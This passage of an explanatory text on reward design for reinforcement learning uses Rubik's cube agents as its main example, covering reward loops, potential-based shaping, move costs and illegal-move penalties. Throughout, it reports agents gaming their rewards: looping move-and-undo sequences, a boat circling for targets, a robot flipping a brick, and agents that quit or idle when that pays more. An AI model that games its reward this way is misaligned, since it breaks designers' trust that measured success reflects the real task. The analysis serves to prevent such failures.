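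This result doesn't show how much the negative sign contributed, because the heuristic was also far better than the sticker score. The heuristic's rankings had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ones.

An agent rewarded only for improvement gets nothing for staying where it is, but it may find ways to be rewarded for the same improvement repeatedly. Cheng and colleagues saw their agent repeatedly make a move and undo it to collect an intermediate reward.

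### When the solution is too far in the future

A wrong heuristic, a reward for lingering and a short-sighted learner can all leave an agent stuck at 44 correct stickers, but they need different fixes. A short-sighted learner gives too little weight to rewards that are many steps away, so it can remain stuck even if the designer removes the reward for lingering.

Suppose the episode continued after the cube was solved, so that the agent could stay there and earn 1 at every step. Staying at the solved cube would then always be worth more than staying anywhere else, but from the position with 44 correct stickers, the agent would need 17 turns to get there. The table compares staying at that position with solving the cube in an episode that never ends. The third column counts only the rewards from the moment the cube is solved. The last column gives the average number of correct stickers that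 the 16 positions along the way would need for the two choices to be worth the same.

| γ | Value of staying at 44 correct stickers | Value of staying at the solved cube from turn 17 | Correct stickers needed on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.3 | 0.04 | 43.9 |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 41.7 |
| 0.99 | 81.5 | 85.1 | none |

The three rows differ only in the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.99, the agent should solve the cube however low the score falls on the way. With γ = 0.75 or 0.9, it should stay where it is unless the score remains high throughout, which is unlikely when every turn from the starting position lowers it.

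Nagel's standard reward function gives no reward for staying in place, so lingering cannot explain the two failures she observed with it. They came from the wrong heuristic combined with short-sighted learning. The solving bonus made solutions more valuable and a higher discount factor more useful. With the standard reward alone, raising γ from 0.75 to 0.85 had no clear effect. With the bonus and entropy term, the success rate rose steadily from 20.5% at γ = 0.75 to 21.9% at γ = 0.9.

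That increase gave a bonus on the seventeenth turn about 18 times as much weight, yet the success rate rose by only 1.4 points. A likely reason is that a high discount factor makes a distant reward count for more but doesn't make the agent more likely to reach it.

### The same faults in a brick-stacking robot

Several years earlier, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) ran into similar problems in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, which used a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. With a reward only for stacked bricks, the agents made no progress. The researchers added rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick and 0.25 for holding it at least 3 centimetres above the table, while stacked bricks earned 1. The agents learned to grasp the brick but got no further. The agents learned the whole task only with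 additional rewards that varied smoothly with distance, including one that rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approached the other.

While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues found that an agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. They had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, so the agent could get the reward just by flipping the brick. The height of one point was a poor heuristic for whether the arm had picked up the brick, just as the number of correct stickers is a poor heuristic for how close the cube is to solved.

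Other agents grasped the brick in a way that earned the reward but made stacking impossible. As with a partly solved cube, the agents would have had to undo their apparent progress to finish.

Some agents held the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. This resembles lingering on the cube, but stacking may well have earned more in total. In the final experiments, successful policies earned more than 100 in episodes of 150 steps, which is possible only if stacked bricks kept earning 1 at every step. Holding the brick earned 0.25 per step, or at most 37.5 per episode. If the earlier designs rewarded stacking in the same way, those agents gave up a much larger return to avoid a brief loss.

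## Reward loops and potential-based shaping

Cheng and colleagues' agent exploited a reward loop by repeatedly making a move and undoing it. A reward loop is a series of moves that returns to its starting point and earns a reward each time. Such loops arise when a designer rewards progress but doesn't penalize losing it.

A loop on the 3×3×3 cube needs only two turns. Suppose the agent earns 1 for solving the cube and also earns the increase in the sticker score whenever a turn raises it. Turns that lower the score cost nothing. If the right face is one quarter turn from its solved position and everything else is in order, 42 stickers are correct. Turning the left face puts twelve more stickers on the wrong faces and lowers the count to 30, at no cost. Turning it back raises the count to 42 again and earns 12/54, or 0.22. If the agent does this forever, its return at γ = 0.99 is

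12/54 × (γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = 12/54 × γ ÷ (1 − γ²) ≈ 11.1

Solving the cube immediately earns 1.22, which is 1 for the solution and 0.22 for the last twelve stickers. Every solution passes through a position one turn from solved, where looping is always worth more than finishing, so the best policy under this reward never solves the cube.

A step limit reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. In a 50-step episode, an agent could loop for 48 steps and solve the cube on the 49th, for a return of about 5.0, four times what it would get for solving the cube straight away.

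The loop is worth more than the solution only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.91. At Nagel's usual value of 0.75, the loop is worth just 0.38, but a solution 17 turns away is worth very little too. Raising γ to fix that also increases the value of loops.

### Loops in other tasks

The best-known reward loop comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

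Klassen reduces the problem to a line of four positions with a goal at the end. Each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds a reward of 3 for each forward step, a forward step earns 2 and a backward step still earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough will earn more than one that goes to the goal.

*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a soccer robot rewarded for getting the ball as well as for scoring. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. It isn't penalized for losing contact, so it can repeatedly earn the reward for getting the ball.

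For the third case, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

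DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. OpenAI, however, says that the game's score was the agent's whole reward and that the game did not directly reward progress around the course. The designer would first have had to add a reward for finishing the race, because improving how the targets were rewarded would not have been enough.

### The theorem of 1999

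A simple fix is to penalize the agent for losing progress. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows exactly how large the penalty must be to ensure that the added reward never changes the optimal policy.

Their method gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The potential works like height on a hill: a walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height, whatever the route. If R is the task's own reward, the designer adds a second reward F for each move from a state s to the next state s′. F is potential-based if some function Φ exists such that

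F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every state s, action a and next state s′. The γ in this formula must be the agent's own discount factor. The theorem applies to tasks with a finite number of states and has two parts:

- If F is potential-based, R + F has exactly the same optimal policies as R, whatever the task's reward and the effects of its actions.
- If F is not potential-based, there is some task in which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

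The theorem holds when γ is below 1. It also holds when γ = 1 if every policy is certain to eventually reach an end state that the agent can never leave and where it earns no more reward. In that case, Φ must be 0 at the end state. The cube without a step limit does not meet the conditions for γ = 1, because an agent can turn a face back and forth forever. A designer therefore needs either a γ below 1 or a step limit.

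The first part follows from adding up the rewards. Over three steps, the added rewards have a discounted total of

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After N steps, the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). As N grows, the first term shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This amount depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot influence, so it is the same for every policy and the best policy remains the best.

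The same argument applies to policies that are not optimal. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. If a policy's return is 0.1 below the best possible with the added rewards, it is also 0.1 below the best possible without them.

Klassen's proof uses Q-values, which many learning methods estimate. The optimal Q-value of an action in a state, Q*(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes that action and then behaves optimally. Optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

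Q*(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the shaped task, whose solution is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, shaping doesn't change which action is best.

The second part is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose two routes lead from the same state to the same destination, but the added rewards on the first route total Δ more than those on the second. Someone could then design a task where the agent must choose between these routes and the task's own reward is Δ/2 higher on the second. The second route is the right choice for the task, but including the added rewards gives the first a total that is Δ/2 higher.

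To be safe in every task, the added rewards must therefore have the same total on every route between any two given states. If they do, they have a potential Φ, where Φ(s) is the total the agent collects on the way from some fixed state to s. With discounting, the argument must also account for routes of different lengths.

A reward loop breaks this rule because a route that includes the loop earns more than one that doesn't. A reward without loops can still break it. An agent cannot earn Nagel's standard reward twice for the same progress, but it can earn more by spreading that progress over several turns, so it could prefer a detour.

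### The loop with the charge included

Potential-based shaping removes the incentive to repeat the two-turn loop. Suppose the potential is the sticker score, except that the solved cube has a potential of 0 because the episode ends there. At γ = 0.99, turning the left face out of place gives a reward of −0.228, and turning it back gives 0.214. With the second reward discounted, each round trip totals about −0.015.

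| Reward | Return for solving at once | Return for looping forever | Advantage of solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for solving | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 for solving, plus every rise in the score | 1.22 | 11.06 | −9.83 |
| 1 for solving, plus γΦ(next) − Φ(current) | 0.22 | −0.78 | 1.00 |

Potential-based shaping lowers both returns by 0.78, the potential of the starting position. The advantage of solving the cube is again exactly 1, as with the sparse reward.

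Parr notes that people who use this method sometimes leave out the discount factor and simply pay Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This plain difference is equal to

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The first part is potential-based. The second is a reward for the level of the potential, which gives the agent a reason to stay in states where the potential is high. For the sticker score, this reward is at most 0.01 per step at γ = 0.99 and at most 0.25 at γ = 0.75.

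Suppose the agent starts from the position with 44 correct stickers, 17 quarter turns from solved. It has an idle action, γ is 0.75, and it earns 1 for solving the cube. With the plain difference, idling forever earns 0. Solving the cube earns a negative total unless the positions along the way average more than 43 correct stickers, with earlier positions weighted more heavily. Since every turn from the starting position lowers the score, the agent should stay where it is.

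With γ in the formula, idling is worth −0.81 and solving is worth about 0.01 more, so solving is the better choice. Solving has the same 0.01 advantage under the sparse reward at this γ. Potential-based shaping preserves this difference, so when the solution is distant, solving remains only very slightly better than idling.

*Jumanji*, a collection of 22 reinforcement learning environments by Bonnet, Luo and colleagues (2023), includes a puzzle in which the player slides tiles into an empty slot on a 5×5 board until they are in order. Each newly correct tile adds 1 to the reward and each newly wrong tile subtracts 1. This is a plain difference reward whose potential is the number of correct tiles, and it is exactly potential-based only if γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, sliding a tile into place and out again earns a discounted total of 0.01. Repeating this forever earns only about 0.5, half the reward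 for one correct tile.

The penalty for wrong tiles therefore makes loops almost worthless. But the task gives no separate reward for solving the puzzle, so the difference reward is the only reward. Without discounting, the return is the number of correct tiles at the end minus the number at the start. An agent that finishes with two tiles wrong earns only two points less than one that solves the puzzle.

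Other environments in the same collection use different rewards. In the Rubik's cube environment, the agent earns 1 for solving the cube and 0 otherwise. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent loses 0.1 per step, gains 1 when a box moves onto a target, loses 1 when a box moves off one, and earns 10 for completing the puzzle. The box rewards give the agent the feedback of a difference reward, and the completion reward gives it a clear reason to finish.

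### Why the potential must be zero at the end of an episode

The cancellation in the proof leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which disappears only if the process continues forever. Training episodes end, and Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the leftover term can then change the optimal policy, because the agent's actions determine the state in which the episode ends.

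In his example, the agent chooses between two goals. The first earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent starts at a potential of 0, so the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first goal and 100 + 10γ for the second. To maximize the shaped reward, the agent should therefore choose the worthless goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

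Grześ solves this by setting the potential to 0 in whatever state the episode ends. The last step then subtracts the potential the agent has built up. A state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without ending there. An earlier suggestion, to give no shaping reward on the last step, does not work because the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the total reward.

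The cube has only one goal, but a step limit can end an episode in any position. Consider a 50-step episode with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for solving the cube, and a designer who forgets to set the final potential to zero. The possible endings are worth the following amounts, before subtracting the starting potential, which is the same for all of them:

| End of the episode | Task reward | Leftover potential | Total |
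|---|---|---|---|
| Solved on the last step | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Unsolved, 44 correct stickers | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Unsolved, 14 correct stickers | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Suppose an agent at the position with 44 correct stickers can either stay there or attempt a solution that will leave 14 correct stickers if it fails. The attempt is worth making only if it succeeds almost one time in three. Under the sparse reward, an attempt with any chance of success is better than staying. Setting the final potential to zero removes the third column and makes such an attempt better than staying again.

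This correction can make learning harder. An agent that runs out of time with 44 correct stickers loses 0.81 on its last step. If the agent cannot observe how many steps remain, the same turn from the same position sometimes brings this loss and sometimes doesn't.

### What the guarantee leaves to the learner

The theorem compares policies by their returns and does not cover how an agent finds a good one. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed how little potential-based shaping changes for one common method. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After every step, it changes the estimate by a small fraction of the error

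r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward just received. Wiewiora compared two such learners with the same experiences. The first receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but its initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state.

Both learners' errors include γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The first learner gets this term from the reward. The second gets γΦ(s′) from its estimate for the next state and −Φ(s) from its estimate for the current one. The errors are therefore equal, and so are the updates, which means the two learners' estimates always differ by Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, the learners behave identically if they choose actions by comparing these estimates, as almost all do.

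For such a learner, a potential is only an initial guess about how good each state is. On the 2×2×2 cube, a designer could write the guess directly into a table and skip the shaping rewards. A neural network has no separate entry for each position, so shaping rewards are often an easier way to supply the guess.

A poor guess can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where an agent must reach a goal. If the initial estimates are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent keeps moving on to untried actions.

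The sticker score is usually too low in this sense. At γ = 0.99, the optimal value of a position 20 quarter turns from solved is 0.83, while random positions have an average sticker score of 0.26. Raising the initial estimates would not be enough on the full cube, because it has far too many positions for an agent to try everything.

#### Why REINFORCE would gain little

Potential-based shaping has even less effect on REINFORCE, the method Nagel started with. REINFORCE makes a turn more or less probable according to the return Gₜ that follows it. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the added rewards change this return to Gₜ − Φ(sₜ). The subtracted amount Φ(sₜ) is the same whichever action the agent chooses, and because the action probabilities always add up to 1, subtracting it doesn't change the average update to the policy.

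Potential-based shaping would therefore leave the average update the same as with the sparse reward. It could make the updates more or less noisy, but an agent that never solved the cube would still have nothing to learn from. Nagel's standard reward did better than the sparse one, which was possible only because it is not potential-based. It gave REINFORCE new information about which turns to prefer, though it could also favor the wrong ones.

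#### When correct rewards look wrong

Q-learning can fail even with a perfect potential. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained an agent to go from one corner of a 25×25 grid to the opposite corner. They used each square's optimal value as the potential, which makes the shaped reward zero for every optimal move and negative for every other move.

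With initial Q-values of 1 or −1, the agent had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. If the values start at 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all, possibly several times. If they start at −1, even a bad move turns out better than expected, so the agent repeats whichever move it tries first. Initial values of 0 led to fast learning, although the agent took longer to become reliable. Müller and Kudenko conclude that the best initial value is slightly below zero, where an optimal move looks better than expected and a bad one looks worse.

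They also point out that a small improvement can earn a negative reward. With a positive potential, the shaping reward is positive only if the potential rises by more than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. For the sticker score at γ = 0.75, this means the number of correct stickers must rise by more than a third. Going from 30 to 36 correct stickers earns −0.06, while idling at 30 earns −0.14. The improvement is still the better choice, but an agent whose initial value estimates are zero may avoid it after trying it once.

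To address this, Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every state that doesn't end an episode. This shifts all the ordinary rewards by the same amount, so the designer can match them to the initial Q-values. But the step that ends the episode now brings a large gain or loss, which can make the agent seek or avoid every ending, including the goal. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the method less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where the agent must reach a particular goal, and both conditions apply to the cube with a 50-step limit.

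### The ideal potential

The best guess about how good a state is would be its optimal value, V*(s), the return from that state under the best policy. If Φ = V*, every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of zero. Klassen notes that this would make learning easy, because the agent would no longer have to look ahead.

For the cube with a reward of 1 for solving it, V* is γᵈ⁻¹, where d is the true distance in quarter turns. A turn that reduces the distance by one earns

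γ × γᵈ⁻² − γᵈ⁻¹ = 0

The turn that solves the cube also earns 0, because the agent receives 1 for the solution and loses a potential of 1. A turn away from the solution at distance d earns −(1 − γ²)γᵈ⁻¹, which is about −0.017 when γ = 0.99 and d = 17. An agent with access to these rewards could solve any cube by always choosing a turn that earns 0.

To compute this potential, however, the designer needs the true distance of every position the agent may reach, which shaping itself cannot provide. Someone who has those distances can solve the cube without any training by choosing turns that reduce them, so finding the ideal potential is the same problem as solving the puzzle.

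Ng and colleagues recommended potentials based on distances and subgoals, which only approximate V*. Klassen describes one of their tests, a grid in which each step gave a reward of -1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the number of steps to the goal by adding the horizontal and vertical distances in squares and dividing by 0.8. They used two potentials, the negative of this estimate and half that value.

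In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated number of steps to the goal.

These estimates are good because the grids lack the interference that makes the cube difficult. A step towards the goal doesn't move anything else out of place, and a flag stays collected. A designer who used one of Korf's four heuristics as a potential on the cube would keep the guarantee but guide the learner poorly.

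The designer does not need a good potential before training starts. Grześ notes that the potential can change during training, under fairly mild conditions, without affecting the guarantee, so it could come from distances that a program is still learning.

### Other harmless changes to a reward

The second part of the theorem is about rewards that must be safe in every possible task, but a designer who works only on the cube needs a reward that is safe there. The lecture notes *4 Inverse RL* point out that more changes to the reward may be harmless once the task is fixed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sets out to describe all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

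For a single task, a change to the reward is harmless if the actions with the highest Q-value in each state stay the same, even if the differences between Q-values change. For example, a designer could give a reward of 1 for every turn that reduces the true distance to the solved cube and −1 for every turn that increases it. A wrong turn at distance d then lowers the return by 2 − γᵈ − γᵈ⁺¹ compared with a correct turn. This is positive when γ is below 1, so the shortest solutions remain the best.

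Yet this reward is not potential-based. From a position two turns from solved, moving one turn closer and back earns 1 − γ, while moving one turn away and back loses 1 − γ. A potential-based reward would give both round trips the same value, since they start and end in the same position. The reward is safe on the cube because of how distances work there, but the designer had to know the true distances to build it. A designer who doesn't know them can use a potential-based reward, because its guarantee doesn't depend on knowing the solution.

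Whether a change is harmless also depends on how the agent uses the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 never changes the optimal policy. But Skalse and colleagues also consider agents that favor better actions but don't always choose the best one. In one such policy, an action's probability falls exponentially with the gap between its optimal Q-value and that of the best action. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes these gaps 10 times larger, so the agent chooses the best action more often.

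Potential-based shaping leaves this policy unchanged because it shifts the values of all actions in a state equally. It also leaves the best policy unchanged for an agent with an entropy term, like the one in Nagel's best reward. Rescaling the rewards, however, changes how much that agent explores.

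## Move costs and penalties for illegal moves

A move cost, or move penalty, is the simplest reward to add because it needs no heuristic. Its effect depends on how the agent learns and on whether an episode can end without a solution.

Suppose solving the cube earns 1, each quarter turn subtracts 0.01, and there is no discounting. A solution in n turns then earns 1 − 0.01n, which is 0.80 for 20 turns and 0.78 for 22. Without the move cost, both solutions would earn 1. Koenig (1997) points out in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* that an agent rewarded only at the goal needs discounting to learn short routes, while an agent penalized for each action can learn them without it. If each turn subtracts 1 and there is no bonus for solving the cube, the highest possible return from a position is minus its true distance from the goal in quarter turns. A position's cost-to-go is the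 lowest total move cost of any route from it to the goal.

The move cost of turning a face and turning it back is also the same, 0.02, however far the cube is from solved. With discounting alone, at γ = 0.75, this detour lowers the return by 0.44 when the cube is one turn from solved but by only 0.002 when it is 20 turns away.

Combining a move cost with discounting adds less than it seems to, because the cost is then a form of potential-based shaping. Suppose every unsolved position has a potential of 1 and the solved cube has a potential of 0. At γ = 0.99, the shaping reward for a turn between two unsolved positions is 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01, which equals the move cost. For the turn that solves the cube, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1. The total reward for that turn is the bonus minus the move cost, or 0.99, so the sparse reward for solving must be 1.99. A bonus of 1 with a move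 cost of 0.01 therefore ranks policies exactly as a sparse reward of 1.99 would, provided that an episode can end only at the solved cube.

A step limit breaks that condition, though it does little harm by itself. With a limit of 50 turns, every failed attempt has a return of −0.50, so REINFORCE gets only noise from an agent's failures. Many policy gradient methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, which Nagel describes as a common way to reduce noise. If the baseline accounts for the number of steps left, subtracting it leaves nothing to learn from. The move cost guides the agent only once some attempts succeed, because the return for a 20-turn solution is then 0.20 higher than for a 40-turn one.

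### How a constant cost can drive exploration

The same constant cost helps another kind of learner before its first success. Earlier research concluded that a reinforcement learning agent without prior knowledge might need a number of steps exponential in the number of states to reach a goal. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that a small change to the initial estimates or to the rewards, such as penalizing every action, avoids this.

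Their main example is Q-learning. Suppose its estimates for all actions start at zero, the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, and every action has a predictable result. After each action, the agent replaces the estimate with

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

If only the goal earns a reward, every action's estimated value stays at 0 until the agent reaches the goal. The agent has no record of what it has tried, so at best it moves at random. If each action earns −1, the estimate for an action drops to −1 or lower as soon as the agent tries it. Untried actions still have an estimate of 0, so the agent takes those first.

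The cube scrambled with R and then U shows the effect. Suppose the agent gets repeated attempts of two turns each, always from this position. It first tries all twelve turns from the start, then keeps returning to the resulting positions until it has tried all twelve turns from each. Once it has tried every turn from one of these positions, its estimate for the turn leading there falls to −2 or lower on the next visit, and it moves on to the others. The agent makes at most 13 attempts with each of the eleven wrong first turns and at most 12 with the correct one, so it is certain to solve the cube within 155 attempts. An agent choosing turns at random would have a 34% chance of not solving it in that many attempts.

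Koenig and Simmons proved that, for a puzzle with n states, the number of steps to the goal grows no faster than n³. In an earlier paper, *Exploration with and without a Map*, they showed that no method can guarantee a lower order of growth if it has to try actions to learn their effects. Their example is a row of states with the goal at the end. From each state, one action leads a step forward and the others lead back to each earlier state. An unlucky agent tries all the backward actions first and must walk forward again after each one. With ten states, it can need 165 steps. An agent moving at random would need about 703,000 on average.

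In some other puzzles, an agent can benefit from recording where each action led, because it can then take the shortest known route to the next untried action. In one family of state spaces, this reduced the worst case from the order of n³ to the order of n². A program for the cube has an even greater advantage, because it can calculate the result of any turn without trying it.

The agent can explore this way without a move cost. Koenig shows that Q-learning has the same n³ bound if only the goal earns a reward, γ is below 1 and all estimates start at 1. In both cases the initial estimates are at least as high as the returns the agent can get, so the agent keeps trying new actions, as in the work that Wiewiora cites. A designer who used a move cost but started the estimates far below the true values would lose this effect.

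REINFORCE keeps no value estimate for each turn, so it has no record of which turns it has tried. The same move cost can therefore make Q-learning search systematically without guiding REINFORCE's search.

A Q-learning agent avoids repeating itself but has no reason to prefer one untried turn to another, so each additional scrambling turn still makes the search roughly twelve times longer. The agent also needs a table with separate entries for each position, and the 3×3×3 cube has too many positions for that. A neural network can replace the table, but changing its estimate for one position also changes its estimates for others, including positions the agent has never visited.

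### When giving up pays more than trying

A move cost becomes risky when the agent can end the episode without solving the cube. Turning a face can't do this, but a designer might add an action for giving up, and a language model can stop writing moves. An idle action poses the same risk if the designer penalizes turns but not idling.

Suppose again that solving the cube earns 1 and each move costs 0.01. A solution takes 20 moves, a failed attempt runs to the limit of 50, and there is no discounting. Quitting immediately earns 0. If the agent's chance of success is p, an attempt earns on average

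p × (1 − 0.20) − (1 − p) × 0.50 = 1.3p − 0.50

This is positive only if p is above 0.385. An agent that can solve the cube one time in three should therefore not try. For a bonus B, a cost c, a solution of n moves and a limit of L moves, an attempt is worth making if

p > cL ÷ (B + c(L − n))

The threshold rises quickly with the cost.

| Cost per move | Return for solving in 20 moves | Return for failing | Chance of success needed |
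|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.98 | −0.05 | 4.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | −0.25 | 21.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 38.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | −1.00 | 62.5% |
| 0.03 | 0.40 | −1.50 | 78.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | −2.50 | an attempt is never better |

At a cost of 0.05 per move, even an agent that is certain to solve the cube earns no more than it would by quitting. A longer time limit also raises the chance of success the agent needs for trying to match quitting. With a cost of 0.01 per move and a limit of 100 moves, it needs a 55.6% chance, though the extra time may also make it more likely to succeed.

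These figures assume that an agent must continue to the limit once it starts an attempt. If it can stop after 20 unsuccessful moves, it risks only 0.20, and an attempt is worth making when p is above 0.2, so the incentive to quit is weaker but remains.

The problem is worst at the start of training, when the agent has almost no chance of success. If p is 0.001, an attempt is worth making only if the cost per move is below about 0.00002. If the cost is higher, the agent may learn to quit at once, and p then stays low because the agent gets no practice. Nagel's best agent solved 21.9% of its test cubes. With a cost of 0.01 per move and a 50-move limit, even that agent would have received more reward by quitting on every cube, and more still by attempting only the easy ones.

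The designer can prevent this by penalizing an agent that quits for the moves it avoids. If quitting after k moves carries a penalty of 0.01 × (50 − k), then quitting and failing both earn a total of −0.50, and any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. With discounting, this is the fix that Grześ proposed for leftover potential. At γ = 0.99, lowering the final potential from 1 to 0 penalizes an agent that quits as much as a penalty of 0.01 per move forever.

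Alternatively, the designer can end episodes only when the agent reaches the goal, as in the two grid tasks where Jena and colleagues found that negative rewards worked.

#### Traps that the agent cannot leave

In some tasks the agent can fail permanently without the episode ending, so it keeps incurring the move cost. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied robots that might fall down a staircase or get stuck on a steep slope. They showed that if some plan can reach the goal, the plan with the highest expected undiscounted return under action penalties also reaches it. With discounting, the plan with the highest expected return may not reach the goal.

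Discounting makes the total cost of being stuck forever finite. Suppose each step costs 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A safe route of 20 steps costs 18.2, a risky route of five steps costs 4.9, and being stuck from the first step costs 100. The risky route is better on average if the chance of getting stuck is below 14%. Without discounting, being stuck forever has an infinite cost, so the agent should take the safe route however small the risk.

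The cube has no traps, because the agent can solve it from every position, but Sokoban has many. Its player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner away from its target makes the puzzle impossible to finish.

### What an illegal move can buy

A move that is legal in one position may be illegal in another. On the 5×5 sliding-tile board, four moves are available when the empty slot is in the interior, three at an edge and two in a corner. If the slot is equally likely to be anywhere, a fifth of random moves are illegal. In Sokoban, the player can try to walk into a wall. On the cube, illegal moves are a problem for language models that write their moves as text, and rewards for correctly formatted answers address the same kind of error.

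The usual way to handle an illegal move is to leave the position unchanged and deduct a small penalty. The agent can then use illegal moves to stay in place, and it will do so whenever the alternatives seem worse than the penalty.

Suppose the penalty for an illegal move is 0.05. The agent's reward also includes the change in the sticker score, and every legal move from its current position lowers that score by 0.10. If the agent has learned a solution, it should still make a legal move, since solving the cube will recover the 0.10 and earn the bonus. An agent that has never found the solution has only learned from the immediate losses, so it chooses the illegal move because it loses 0.05 instead of 0.10.

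How long the agent stays in the same position depends on the learning method. Suppose a Q-learning agent with γ = 0.9 estimates every legal move at −0.10 and has not yet tried the illegal one, which it estimates at 0. Each illegal move leaves it in the same position and lowers that estimate, first to −0.05, then to −0.095 and then to −0.136. The third estimate is below −0.10, so the agent then makes a legal move.

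A policy gradient agent may have more trouble learning to avoid illegal moves. Suppose its policy already makes them almost all the time. Replacing one with a legal move reduces the reward for that step by 0.05 and leaves the rest of the episode unchanged. Since every such change lowers the return, the policy is a local optimum, even though solving the cube would earn far more.

The designer can remove the preference by making the penalty larger than the most a legal move can lower the score. A turn of the cube can lower it by at most 12/54, or 0.22, so a penalty of 0.25 would be enough. With a level reward, that penalty might not be enough, because an agent at the position with 44 correct stickers would still earn 0.56 for each illegal move.

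A fixed penalty for illegal moves can also encourage the agent to quit. If an illegal move ends the episode with a penalty of 0.05, while a failed attempt carries a penalty of 0.50, the agent should make an illegal move immediately unless its chance of solving the cube is above 34.6%.

Designers sometimes penalize illegal moves and unproductive legal moves equally. In MMST, a routing puzzle in the collection by Bonnet and colleagues, a valid connection earns 10, while making no connection and choosing an invalid action each earn −1. Unless an invalid action incurs both deductions, an agent that doesn't yet know how to make a connection is penalized no more for an illegal move than for a legal one.

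### Removing illegal moves instead

A designer who can tell which moves are illegal can prevent the agent from choosing them, a technique called action masking. A policy network gives each action a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Before this conversion, the mask replaces the score of each illegal action with a large negative number, such as −100 million, which makes its probability practically zero.

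Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, illustrate the calculation with four equally likely actions. Without a mask, each has a probability of 0.25. If the third is illegal, the other three get 0.33 each. Suppose the agent then takes the first action and earns a return of 1. The policy gradient is the direction in which training changes the four scores:

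| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (illegal) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The update does not change the illegal action's score, so the agent learns nothing about that action. Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is still a correct policy gradient for the policy the agent actually follows. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

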